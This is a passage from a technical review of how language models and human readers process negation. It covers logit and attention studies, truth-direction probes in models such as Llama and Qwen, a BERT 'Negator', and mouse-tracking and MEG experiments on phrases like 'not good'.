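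| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

Llama-3.1's accuracy is close to chance when the prompt contains "not". Its sensitivity shows that the "not" almost always moves the logits in the right direction, but in half of the prompts it doesn't move them far enough for the model to answer correctly.

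The sensitivity figure counts a tiny shift as much as a large one, and some of the shift may come from "indeed", which could strengthen "frog" in the affirmative prompts. But the effect depends on the answers. Zhou and colleagues repeated the calculation 500 times with randomly chosen pairs of words, and the average shift was never as large as it was for the real answers. Using "dog" rather than another non-amphibian doesn't matter much. When the researchers averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers, Llama-3.1 scored 54.6% for accuracy on negated prompts and 98.8% for sensitivity.

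### From "not" to "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Zhou and colleagues traced the negation through them in three steps.

#### "Not" reaches the negated word

The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the negated phrase ("amphibian"), compressed it to two numbers and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish negated prompts from affirmative ones. The classifier was nearly perfect by layer 4 on prompts outside its training data, so early attention had evidently carried information about "not" to "amphibian" by that layer.

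A classifier can't show that the model uses this information. Yoon and colleagues provide some causal evidence from another model, Gemma 3 12B. They replaced what attention carries from one group of words to another with its value from the affirmative prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. Replacing what attention carries directly from "not" to the end of the prompt had an effect of only 1.3%, while replacing what it carries from "not" to words such as "the capital of" had a large effect, mostly in layers 8 to 11. So "not" appears to work mainly by changing the hidden states of other words, which then pass the change on.

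#### Attention near layer 14 carries the combined meaning

To find the layers that matter for negation, Zhou and colleagues switched off attention at the last position, a few layers at a time. They restricted each attention head to the current token and the first token, which is only a marker for the start of the text. This disables a head with fairly little disruption, because the last position already gives those two tokens 64% to 80% of its attention, depending on the model. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they switched off the layers around layer 14. They found the same layers when they swapped in attention outputs from the affirmative prompt.

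The researchers then took the dot product of each attention output with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, as the readout does with the last hidden state. The highest results show which tokens' scores the output would raise most. These tokens included "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

To count such cases, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to identify which of the top ten tokens from each of layers 10 to 18 were related to the negated phrase. At least one was related in more than 80% of prompts. Words related to the phrase without the "not", such as "Europeans" when the negated word was "Europe", were among the tokens that the outputs would lower most in more than 30% of prompts. Both counts were highest at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied uses both construction and suppression,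 and that construction contributes more.

The 80% figure is probably too high. Each prompt had ninety chances to yield a related word, from ten tokens at each of nine layers, and the language model was told to accept "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues don't report how often it would find a match in lists from unrelated prompts. The comparison with 30% is also rough, because an output could usefully lower the scores of all the words for amphibians without any of them being in the bottom ten.

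The model usually constructs a contrary. "Solid" leaves out liquids, and "America" leaves out Africa. But when a model has to name a single option, a likely alternative is more useful, such as the wolf in "This is not a dog, it is a wolf".

#### Later layers raise the answer

Between layers 17 and 25, neurons turn the combined meaning into particular words. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each layer's neurons add to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and compared the results for negated and affirmative prompts. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few learned directions, to see what the most important layers contribute. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one direction made "Windows" and ".exe" more likely. For a prompt about things that are not gases at room temperature, another made "metal" and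 "silver" more likely.

This step has the least evidence. The researchers inspected by hand about 50 directions for each of about 20 prompts, and found directions they could interpret for only eight prompts.

### Late attention that favours the associated word

Accuracy is only 50.5%, even though the middle layers appear to promote the right words. Zhou and colleagues found that switching off attention around layer 17 improved the answers to negated prompts. Some attention heads there, which they call shortcut heads, promote words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not".

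Switching off all attention at the last position from layer 17 onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Doing the same in the other five models, each from its own starting layer, brought their accuracy on these prompts to between 64.2% and 68.7%. Accuracy on affirmative prompts fell only slightly, because it had nearly reached its final level by the starting layer.

This is good evidence that late attention hides some correct processing, but late attention doesn't explain all the errors, since nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. The 67.8% figure is also probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried every starting layer on the same prompts and reported the best result.

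Versions of OLMo-2 saved during its training suggest that accuracies near 50% reflect a bias rather than guessing. Accuracy on negated prompts first dropped steeply, then rose and levelled off, while the model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage. This fits a model that first learns which words go together and only later, and incompletely, learns to override those associations.

Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit negations such as "not" and "cannot", and left "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody" to later work. Their prompts follow four templates and have one-word answers. They chose models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and traced the path in detail only in Llama and Mistral. The commercial models that Yoon and colleagues tested may fail for other reasons.

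### A GPT-2 study with a reversed score

Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, also looked for attention heads that handle negation, but their results are hard to use. Their score compares the probability of the same word t after an affirmative and a negated sentence opening:

score = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated)

If t is "Paris", a model that takes account of "not" should assign it a lower probability after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", so the score should be positive. Mofael and colleagues treat a positive score as a failure and a negative one as a success, which appears to be backwards.

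On sentences about capitals, for example, the paper reports a failure rate of 100% and a mean score of 2.04. But by its own formula, GPT-2 made the word less probable after the negation in every case, typically by a factor of about 7.7, which looks like a success.

The conclusion about attention heads also reverses. Switching off the most influential heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6, raised the score. Mofael and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-2 became less sensitive to negation. On the opposite reading of the score, the word became even less probable after the negation, so the heads had been making it more probable, somewhat like the shortcut heads in larger models. Mofael and colleagues suggest at one point that these heads may favour affirmative statements and that removing them could help. But on a separate set of more natural sentences, switching them off lowered the score slightly,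 from 0.762 to 0.755. The study therefore supports little more than that these heads influence which words GPT-2 predicts after a negation.

### Weak corrections and favourite answers

Yoon and colleagues found that "not" shifts the hidden state of Gemma 3 12B in nearly the same way across prompts, which seems at odds with the argument about a fixed vector. They subtracted the hidden state at the end of each affirmative prompt from the one at the end of its negated partner. At layer 22, these differences had an average cosine of 0.853 with their mean, although the prompts covered capitals, colours, relatives and many other subjects. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the hidden state of a negated prompt, the model returned to its answer for the affirmative prompt in up to 48.6% of cases.

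The argument about a fixed vector still holds, because it applies only to a vector added just before the readout. A shift at layer 22 passes through many more layers, which can combine it with the rest of the hidden state and produce a different answer for each prompt. Yoon and colleagues identified three effects in those layers:

- Some attention heads give less weight to the words from which the model retrieves the original answer, such as "Spain".
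- Other heads give more weight to words that describe the kind of answer, such as "the capital of".
- Some neurons raise particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

When the model changed its answer for the negated prompt, one of the heads gave "Spain" and its equivalents 36.3% of its attention in affirmative prompts and 8.6% in negated ones. In the failures, where the model repeated its answer, the share fell less, from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the effect of the "not" on the selected neurons changed the answer in 41.4% of the failures.

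Zhou and colleagues blame interference from late attention, while Yoon and colleagues blame a weak correction. These explanations are similar because an answer changes only if the correction outweighs the support for the original answer. One can therefore describe the same failure as too little correction or too much support for the original answer.

A more serious disagreement is that, within each category, the neurons tended to raise the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. The model seems to fall back on a default city more than it works out what is left after excluding Madrid. If the default is the answer it should avoid, the model is much more likely to repeat that answer. This casts some doubt on construction as Zhou and colleagues describe it, because "America" after "not in Asia" could be a constructed opposite or just the model's default continent. Prompts that pair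 the same category with many different exclusions would help to distinguish these explanations.

#### Training a larger correction

If the shift goes the right way but not far enough, a model might need only more of it. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on exaggerated versions of its own shifts. For each pair of prompts, the target logits are

target = affirmative + β(negated − affirmative)

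where β is 1 or more. They chose the smallest β that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by a margin, and they made the margin larger when the model had been more confident.

Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 7 in the affirmative prompt, and 8 and 7.5 in the negated one. "Madrid" still has the higher logit. If "Paris" must lead by half of Madrid's original lead, or 1.5, then β has to be 1.8. The targets are 10 − 1.8 × 2 = 6.4 for "Madrid" and 7 + 1.8 × 0.5 = 7.9 for "Paris".

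The researchers trained the model on one set of factual questions. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from that set, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the five other sets. The average score on four general tests barely changed, from 78.0% to 77.7%. Ordinary training on example answers changed slightly more answers (96.8% and 86.5%), but the model then relied heavily on a few alternatives. Two methods that mainly penalize the original answer made the model avoid it, but the model then gave the wrong kind of answer much more often.

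The success on other sets suggests that the untrained model already had most of what the task requires. Amplifying the remainder of a CLIP query also built on what the model already had, though CLIP had much less to amplify.

### Does negation carry over to new verbs?

A general "not" should work the same way on a verb the model has never seen negated. Kletz and colleagues tested a version of this with BERT, using pairs such as "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car". They trained a small network, the Negator, to turn BERT's hidden state at "buy" in the affirmative sentence into the one in the negated sentence. They trained it on 11,708 pairs and tested it on 2,927 pairs with verbs that were not in the training set.

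The Negator's output vectors had an average cosine of 0.79 with the target vectors. The input and target vectors already had a cosine of 0.96, so the Negator's output was further from the target than its input had been.

The Negator did better on a different test. Kletz and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a verb's hidden state whether the sentence was negated. The classifier was right about 96% of the time, and it labelled 99.9% of the Negator's vectors as negated. The Negator thus moved almost every vector across the boundary between affirmative and negated, though it also disturbed other information. The shift worked even for verbs outside the Negator's training data, which suggests that BERT encodes polarity in much the same way for different verbs.

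When the Negator was applied to verbs that were already negated, the classifier still labelled 99.9% of the results as negated. Kletz and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's encoding of negation is incomplete, because negating twice should restore the affirmative. That conclusion seems too strong. The Negator was trained only on affirmative verbs, so its training didn't teach it to make negated verbs affirmative, and a second network trained to do that succeeded. Since the classifier can distinguish the two kinds of verb, a single network trained on both might learn to reverse either.

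Kletz and colleagues also retrained the Negator for hidden words and inserted it just before BERT's readout, to see whether it would improve completions of sentences like "Birds cannot ...". Applying it once to the negated sentences reduced the share of unchanged top words only modestly, from 32–90% to 24–77%. Applying it five times reduced the share to 7–25%, but BERT then completed "Birds cannot" with "property", so the repeated changes had affected much more than polarity.

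## Language models reading true and false statements that contain "not"

"Paris is not in Japan" is a complete statement, so a language model doesn't have to supply a missing word. Researchers can test whether the model's hidden state at the end of the statement depends on whether the statement is true. Adding "not" reverses a statement's truth value, so a network that encodes truth has to encode that reversal.

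### The search for a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compiled lists of simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and made new versions of some lists by adding "not" to each statement.

To find where a model might encode truth, they gave Llama 2 13B two statements labelled as true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" without a label. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and measured how far the prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". As expected, the prediction moved when they replaced states at the city's name or states that already encode the answer. It also moved when they replaced states at the statement's last word and full stop, where attention can combine information from the whole statement.

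At this position, true and false statements formed separate groups even in a two-dimensional plot. Marks and Tegmark found a direction between the groups by simple subtraction:

truth direction = average state of true statements − average state of false statements

A statement's score is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model trained to predict the next word might encode truth, even though people also write false things. If true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false, knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what follows. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this pattern. It memorized individual facts within a few steps, and much later learned to separate true from false along a direction,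 which reduced its loss. They also found supporting evidence in ordinary pretrained models, though this doesn't show that those models learned truth in the same way.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier methods. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a small non-linear network to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. Collin Burns and colleagues had looked for a direction in those states without labels, by comparing statements with opposite truth values.

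In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of their own work, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that both methods they tested on LLaMA 30B failed to generalize in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned some feature that was correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

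Marks and Tegmark suggest that the feature might be how closely two names are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. In statements about cities, a close association means that an affirmative statement is true and that a statement with "not" is false. A probe that had learned only association would therefore be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one.

### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

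Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a more complete explanation, which uses two directions. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector μ is the average for all statements on that topic with that polarity. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whether or not the statement contains "not". The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements. If the statement is negated, it points the opposite way, from true to false.

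Suppose t_G lies along the first axis with a strength of 1, and t_P along the second with a strength of 2. Leaving out μ, the formula gives these vectors:

| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Vector | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |

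A probe trained on the two affirmative statements would use the direction (1, 2), which separates them well. But it scores "Paris is not in Japan" at 1 − 4 = −3 and classifies it as false. It also classifies "Paris is not in France" as true, so it gets both negated statements wrong.

If the general direction instead has strength 2 and the polarity-dependent one has strength 1, the probe's direction is (2, 1) and "Paris is not in Japan" has the vector (2, −1). The statement scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the probe correctly labels it true. With strengths g and s, a true negated statement scores g² − s². A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore works on negated ones only if the general direction is stronger.

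The second coordinate is 2 for both statements about France and −2 for both statements about Japan. The product τp is the truth value the statement would have without its "not", so for these statements t_P encodes whether the city and the country match. This is very close to the association Marks and Tegmark proposed. Adding "not" reverses the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged.

A network has to multiply the match by the polarity to get the truth. A weighted sum can't compute this product, as with the black and white discs in Othello-GPT, so the model's non-linear layers have to compute it before a general truth direction can exist.

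Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions to hidden states from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using statements about six topics, including cities, Spanish words, chemical elements and inventors. They repeatedly left one topic out of the fitting and tested the directions on it. They measured the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 0 means every true statement scores lower than every false one. With the general direction, this chance was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. With the polarity-dependent direction, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

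Adding German translations, or statements with "and" or "or", revealed no further direction of similar importance. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along the general direction but not along the polarity-dependent one, so the model doesn't seem to treat every statement as affirmative or negated.

The formula does not fully describe the effect of "not". Affirmative and negated statements have different average hidden states, so "not" also causes a shift unrelated to truth, which the formula includes in μ. Even with this shift removed, the two directions account for only about 10% of the variation in the original hidden states. Reversing the truth coordinate can therefore leave most of the hidden state unchanged.

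### How the effect of "not" grows through the layers

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements differed most there. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe at each layer on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, they scored almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

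The strengths of the two directions explain the change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.1. Variance is proportional to the square of strength, so the polarity-dependent direction was about 1.9 times as strong, close to the ratio of 2 in the example. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more.

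The table shows the example at these three stages. The equal strengths in the middle row are set to 1.6 to keep the vectors about the same length throughout, and the ratio in the last row is only illustrative.

| Strengths, general and polarity-dependent | Stage | Distance "not" moves the vector | Cosine between "Paris is in France" and its negation | Score of "Paris is not in Japan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
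| 1 and 2 | Layer 7 | 2 | 0.6 | −3 |
| 1.6 and 1.6 | Layer 12 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | Later layers | 4 | −0.6 | 3 |

Replacing "France" with "Japan" in the affirmative statement moves the vector by about 4.5 in every row. At layer 7, adding "not" therefore moves the part of the hidden state that encodes truth less than half as far as changing the country does, but in the later layers it moves it nearly as far.

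This also explains a pattern that Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. Further on the two were perpendicular, and in later layers they pointed the same way. By Bürger and colleagues' formula, these directions are t_G − t_P and t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, their cosine is

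(g² − s²) / (g² + s²)

which is −0.6, 0 and 0.6 for the three rows of the table.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage rather than a universal property of truth in language models. This seems right as a criticism of analysing one layer, though the formula still describes the other layers if its strengths can vary. They also write that probes in early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. This is less accurate, because polarity alone can't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", which are both affirmative. The probes must be using something more like the match between the names.

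Opposite words can cause the same kind of reversal as "not". Marks and Tegmark found that statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" had opposite truth directions in Llama 2 13B but the same one in Llama 2 70B. A larger model may therefore get further in using the match between a statement's parts to compute whether the statement is true.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) ran a check on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writing each fact as a true and a false statement, both with and without "not". At layer 14 of 28, a direction derived from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. By the formula above, the polarity-dependent direction was therefore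 about 1.6 times as strong as the general one, so "not" was still the smaller change halfway through this model.

Vicidomini also recovered the polarity-dependent direction without telling the program which statements were negated. The program took the difference between the true and false versions of each statement and found the direction in which these differences were largest, ignoring their signs. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction. In the example with strengths 1 and 2, the differences are (2, 4) for affirmative pairs and (2, −4) for negated ones, so they are also largest along the second axis. The polarity results come from one independent researcher's work on one model, but they agree well with the other studies.

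### How general the general direction is

The prompt can change the direction too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting truth directions were nearly perpendicular to those for the statements alone, though similar across different wordings of the instruction. With the question but without "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for the statements alone. An irrelevant prefix and "Answer:" also changed the directions, but less than a request to judge the statement. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail when a user asks the model whether a statement is true.

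Probes trained on simple facts also did poorly on harder statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on the counting statements scored 0.82 at layer 25, compared with nearly 1 for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues tested only the last position, so the models may have encoded the truth elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

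Bürger and colleagues' results on more natural text are more encouraging. They had Llama 3 8B play roles in different scenarios, such as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites. A classifier based on the general direction, trained only on simple statements, correctly sorted about 94% of 104 clear replies into lies and honest answers. Most lies came from scenarios with an incentive to lie, so the classifier might have detected the incentive rather than the lies. Its accuracy on honest replies in those scenarios was still 82%, but there were only six of them.

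### True, false and neither

Bürger and colleagues' formula puts true and false statements at equal distances on opposite sides of their average. The averages of any two equally large groups lie this way around their overall average, so the formula can't show whether the model represents truth and falsehood as opposites.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third group of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled these "neither", with or without "not". In this scheme, adding "not" swaps true and false but leaves "neither" unchanged, much as a change of turn in Othello swaps "mine" and "yours" but leaves empty squares unchanged.

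Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with between about 3 and 14 billion adjustable numbers, using statements about cities, medicines and definitions. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified invented statements as confidently true or false. The researchers then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", each to distinguish one group from the other two. These probes used every token in the statement, because the last token may not carry all the information about whether the statement is true.

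In every dataset, the directions for "true" and "false" were less opposed than exact opposites, which have a cosine of −1, especially for the probes that generalized best. For these probes, the directions had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 means both lie on one line and 2 means they are perpendicular and equally long. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models encode truth and falsehood as related but distinct signals.

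The third group may cause part of this result. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), so that true and false are exact opposites. If each group's direction is its position minus the average of the other two, the direction for "true" is (1.5, −1.5) and the direction for "false" is (−1.5, −1.5), which are perpendicular. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method is more complicated, but it also compares each group with the other two. Their results are good evidence that one axis isn't enough for all three groups, but weaker evidence that truth and falsehood aren't opposites.

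### Truth or plausibility

True sentences are usually more common than false ones, so these probes could be detecting plausible text rather than truth. Statements containing "not" help separate the two. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of statements with the probability that Llama 2 70B gave them. Among affirmative statements, the correlation was 0.85 for those about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words. Among statements with "not", the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rated "France" as the most probable country.

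So the objection is serious for probes trained only on affirmative statements. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both contain the expected country and have the same value on the polarity-dependent direction, so that direction may well encode plausibility, or an association that makes text plausible. The general direction can't be encoding plausibility alone, because "Paris is not in Japan" has a higher value on it than "Paris is not in France", although the model assigns the second a higher probability.

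This rules out only one of the things a probe might detect instead of truth. Bürger and colleagues removed both of their directions from the hidden states and could still use another direction to separate true from false statements about cities. When they learned such a direction from affirmative and negated statements about cities, it failed on other topics, so it probably reflected something specific to cities. High accuracy on one topic is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects truth.

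The labels are another difficulty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned where Bissau is. A probe trained on such statements learns to predict the researchers' labels, which may differ from what the model has stored. A probe score in the middle can also mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor.

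The last word is one of the easier surface features to rule out. Vicidomini ended every statement with a full stop, so the last token was the same in true and false versions. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the average score in six models was already 0.534 at the embeddings, before any layer had processed the statement. With the full stop, the score there was 0.5, as it should be.

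### Evidence from interventions

Marks and Tegmark's replacement of "Chicago" with "Toronto" showed which positions matter, but it couldn't isolate truth because the replaced states also contained other information about the two cities. To test whether the model uses its truth directions, they then moved hidden states along them, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions from the simple difference of averages had a larger effect than those from other probes. Bürger and colleagues didn't test interventions on their two directions.

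Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad later used a different test. They cut off the last part of a statement, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the hidden state forwards or backwards along a truth direction. They measured how much this changed the probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", compared with a random one of the same length. The effect, in standard deviations of the unexplained variation, was 0.439 for their own "true" direction, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.155 for Marks and Tegmark's.

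These directions therefore affect the models' output as well as what a probe can detect. However, the effects are modest, and the measure uses absolute values, so it also counts shifts in the wrong direction. Marks and Tegmark's direction may have done relatively badly here because predicting "Latvia" is a different task from judging a finished statement.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tests negation more directly. Given an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA", a model has to decide whether "John visited PlaceA" is true, false or unknown. The proposed procedure has two parts:

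- If the assumption and the statement are about different events, the answer is "unknown".
- If they are about the same event, the answer is "true" when their polarities agree and "false" when they differ.

The researchers found one part of the hidden state that represents whether the events match and another that represents whether the polarities agree. Changing both together switched the answer from "unknown" to a definite one, as expected, more reliably than changing either alone. The polarity part also worked across different ways of expressing negation, which is good evidence that the models use something like this comparison.

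But the researchers couldn't rule out that these parts already encode the upcoming answer. Swapping the polarity part between cases where the events matched and cases where they didn't also didn't work reliably. The procedure itself is too simple for some sentences. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the procedure gives "unknown" because the two sentences have different subjects.

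A model can also encode whether a negated statement is true and still answer wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. Linear probes could detect whether negated statements were true almost perfectly in every model. Yet several base models answered questions about these statements poorly, and the further training corrected their answers.

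To find where the correction occurred, Laubrock swapped hidden states between the two versions of a model. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from the states at the positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the states at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested this way. The further training therefore mostly changed how the models used information about truth that they already had. But when Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the same kind of training made their answers worse on average, although probes could still tell the texts apart.

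## Human readers of phrases such as "not good"

Researchers can read and change every number in a language model's hidden states. To study human readers, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as how a hand moves toward an answer or what sensors around the head pick up.

It isn't obvious what such signs should show for "not good", because people disagree about what the phrase means. It could be a longer way of saying "bad". According to the mitigation hypothesis, "not" only weakens the adjective, so "not large" means something like "medium-sized". Aina (2017), in *Not logical*, gives two explanations for this. The meaning of "large" may stay active in memory and colour the result, or listeners may reason that a speaker who meant "small" would have said so. (Occasionally "not" points the other way, as in "This is not hot, it is scalding!")

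Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, tested four hypotheses about how a reader represents "not good":

- as "good", so that "not" has no effect
- as a weakened "good" (mitigation)
- as "bad" (inversion)
- as something off the scale from bad to good, such as "unacceptable"

More than one could be right, at different moments.

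### Following the cursor

In the first experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" on a screen, one word at a time, and moved a mouse to the matching point on a scale. The adjectives formed six pairs of opposites, including "bad" and "good", and "cold" and "hot". The cursor started in the middle, and people had to keep it level with a steadily moving line, so they couldn't wait until they had decided on an answer before moving the mouse.

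For each moment, Zuanazzi and colleagues calculated whether the cursor tended towards the adjective's end of the scale or the opposite end. They then repeated the experiment with 55 new people. They measured times from when the adjective appeared.

| Movement of the cursor | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative phrases, towards the adjective | from 300 ms | from 400 ms |
| Negated phrases, towards the adjective | 450–580 ms | 400–650 ms |
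| Negated phrases, towards the opposite | from 700 ms | from 910 ms |

When people read "not good", their cursor drifted briefly towards "good" before turning back towards "bad". It stopped nearer the middle than it did for "bad". The end point fits Hermann and colleagues' formula, which reverses a word's value and shrinks it, but nothing in the formula corresponds to the early drift.

The repeat matters because the first experiment partly built mitigation into its results. People got negative feedback if they placed "really not good" in the outer fifth at either end of the scale, and the researchers analysed only answers with positive feedback. The repeat dropped this rule and still found that negated phrases ended nearer the middle. (For "not not", the cursor took a different path in the repeat, so the researchers left those phrases out of the timing analysis.)

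Zuanazzi and colleagues' claim that negation "never inverts" an adjective's interpretation is about averages. Ratings varied more for negated phrases than for affirmative ones, so some people may well have sometimes treated "not good" as "bad". The average drift towards "good" could come from a small drift on most occasions or a large one on a few.

Mouse-tracking results have been less stable in other work. *The Cognitive Dynamics of Negated Sentence Verification*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt, with mixed results, to repeat an earlier mouse-tracking study of negation.

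### A decoder for brain signals

In the second experiment, 26 people read similar phrases while 157 sensors recorded the weak magnetic fields that their brain activity produced, a technique called magnetoencephalography (MEG). The adjectives were the low and high ends of four scales: "bad" and "good", "cool" and "warm", "quiet" and "loud", and "dark" and "bright". After each phrase, a number from 0 to 8 appeared, and people indicated whether it matched the phrase's meaning.

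Zuanazzi and colleagues then trained decoders to distinguish low adjectives from high ones. A decoder here is much like a linear probe, but its input is sensor readings instead of a hidden state. They trained a separate decoder for each person and each moment, and scored it by the chance that it ranks a high adjective above a low one, so guessing scores 0.5.

They ran two tests. One trained the decoder only on affirmative phrases and applied it to negated ones. The other trained it on both and compared its accuracy on each. The four hypotheses predict different results:

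| "Not good" represented as | Trained on affirmative phrases, tested on negated ones | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Above chance | Equally accurate on both |
| Weakened good | Above chance | Less accurate on negated phrases |
| Bad | Below chance, with high and low swapped | At chance on both |
| Something else | At chance | At chance on negated phrases |

The decoder trained on affirmative phrases scored above chance on negated ones in four periods between 130 and 550 ms after the adjective appeared. In those periods, its output for "not good" was still closer to "good" than to "bad". The decoder trained on both kinds of phrase was less accurate on negated phrases than on affirmative ones, but the difference was statistically significant only between 130 and 190 ms. Zuanazzi and colleagues conclude that "not" weakens the representation of an adjective without inverting it.

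The labels came from the adjective alone, so above-chance accuracy does not show that the decoder captured the meaning of the whole phrase. If "not good" were labelled low and "not bad" high, the same decoder would score below chance. The early-layer probes that classified "Paris is not in Japan" as false made the same sort of mistake.

The decoder may also have recognized the words rather than their meanings. Zuanazzi and colleagues argue against this because the words share no obvious visual feature and the effect lasts too long to be purely visual. But a linear decoder doesn't need a shared feature. With seven or more independent measurements, it can generally divide eight distinct patterns into any two groups, and the same eight words appeared in the affirmative and negated phrases. A decoder that had only learned to recognize "good" would therefore pass the first test even if the reader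 took "not good" to mean "bad". Testing the decoder on adjectives it wasn't trained on would be more informative.

Accuracy can also fall because the signal becomes more variable, even if the representation is no weaker. Suppose the decoder's scores for high and low adjectives are 2 units apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a high adjective outranks a low one 92% of the time. Halving the distance reduces this to 76%, and so does doubling the standard deviation while keeping the distance the same. "Not" might make the signal more variable, perhaps because readers take different amounts of time to process it.

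The MEG decoders would probably have missed a late reversal in the brain signals. Even with affirmative and negated phrases pooled, a decoder could separate high from low adjectives only until 560 ms, whereas the cursor turned towards the opposite at 700 ms or later. The task may also have mattered, because participants in the MEG experiment could not answer until the number appeared, 1,850 ms after the adjective.

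The evidence about timing is more useful because it counts against the idea that readers finish with the adjective before they turn to the "not". Another decoder could detect whether a phrase contained "not" for up to 720 ms after the adjective appeared, at least in phrases with two modifiers, so information about both words was present at the same time.

### The beta rhythm

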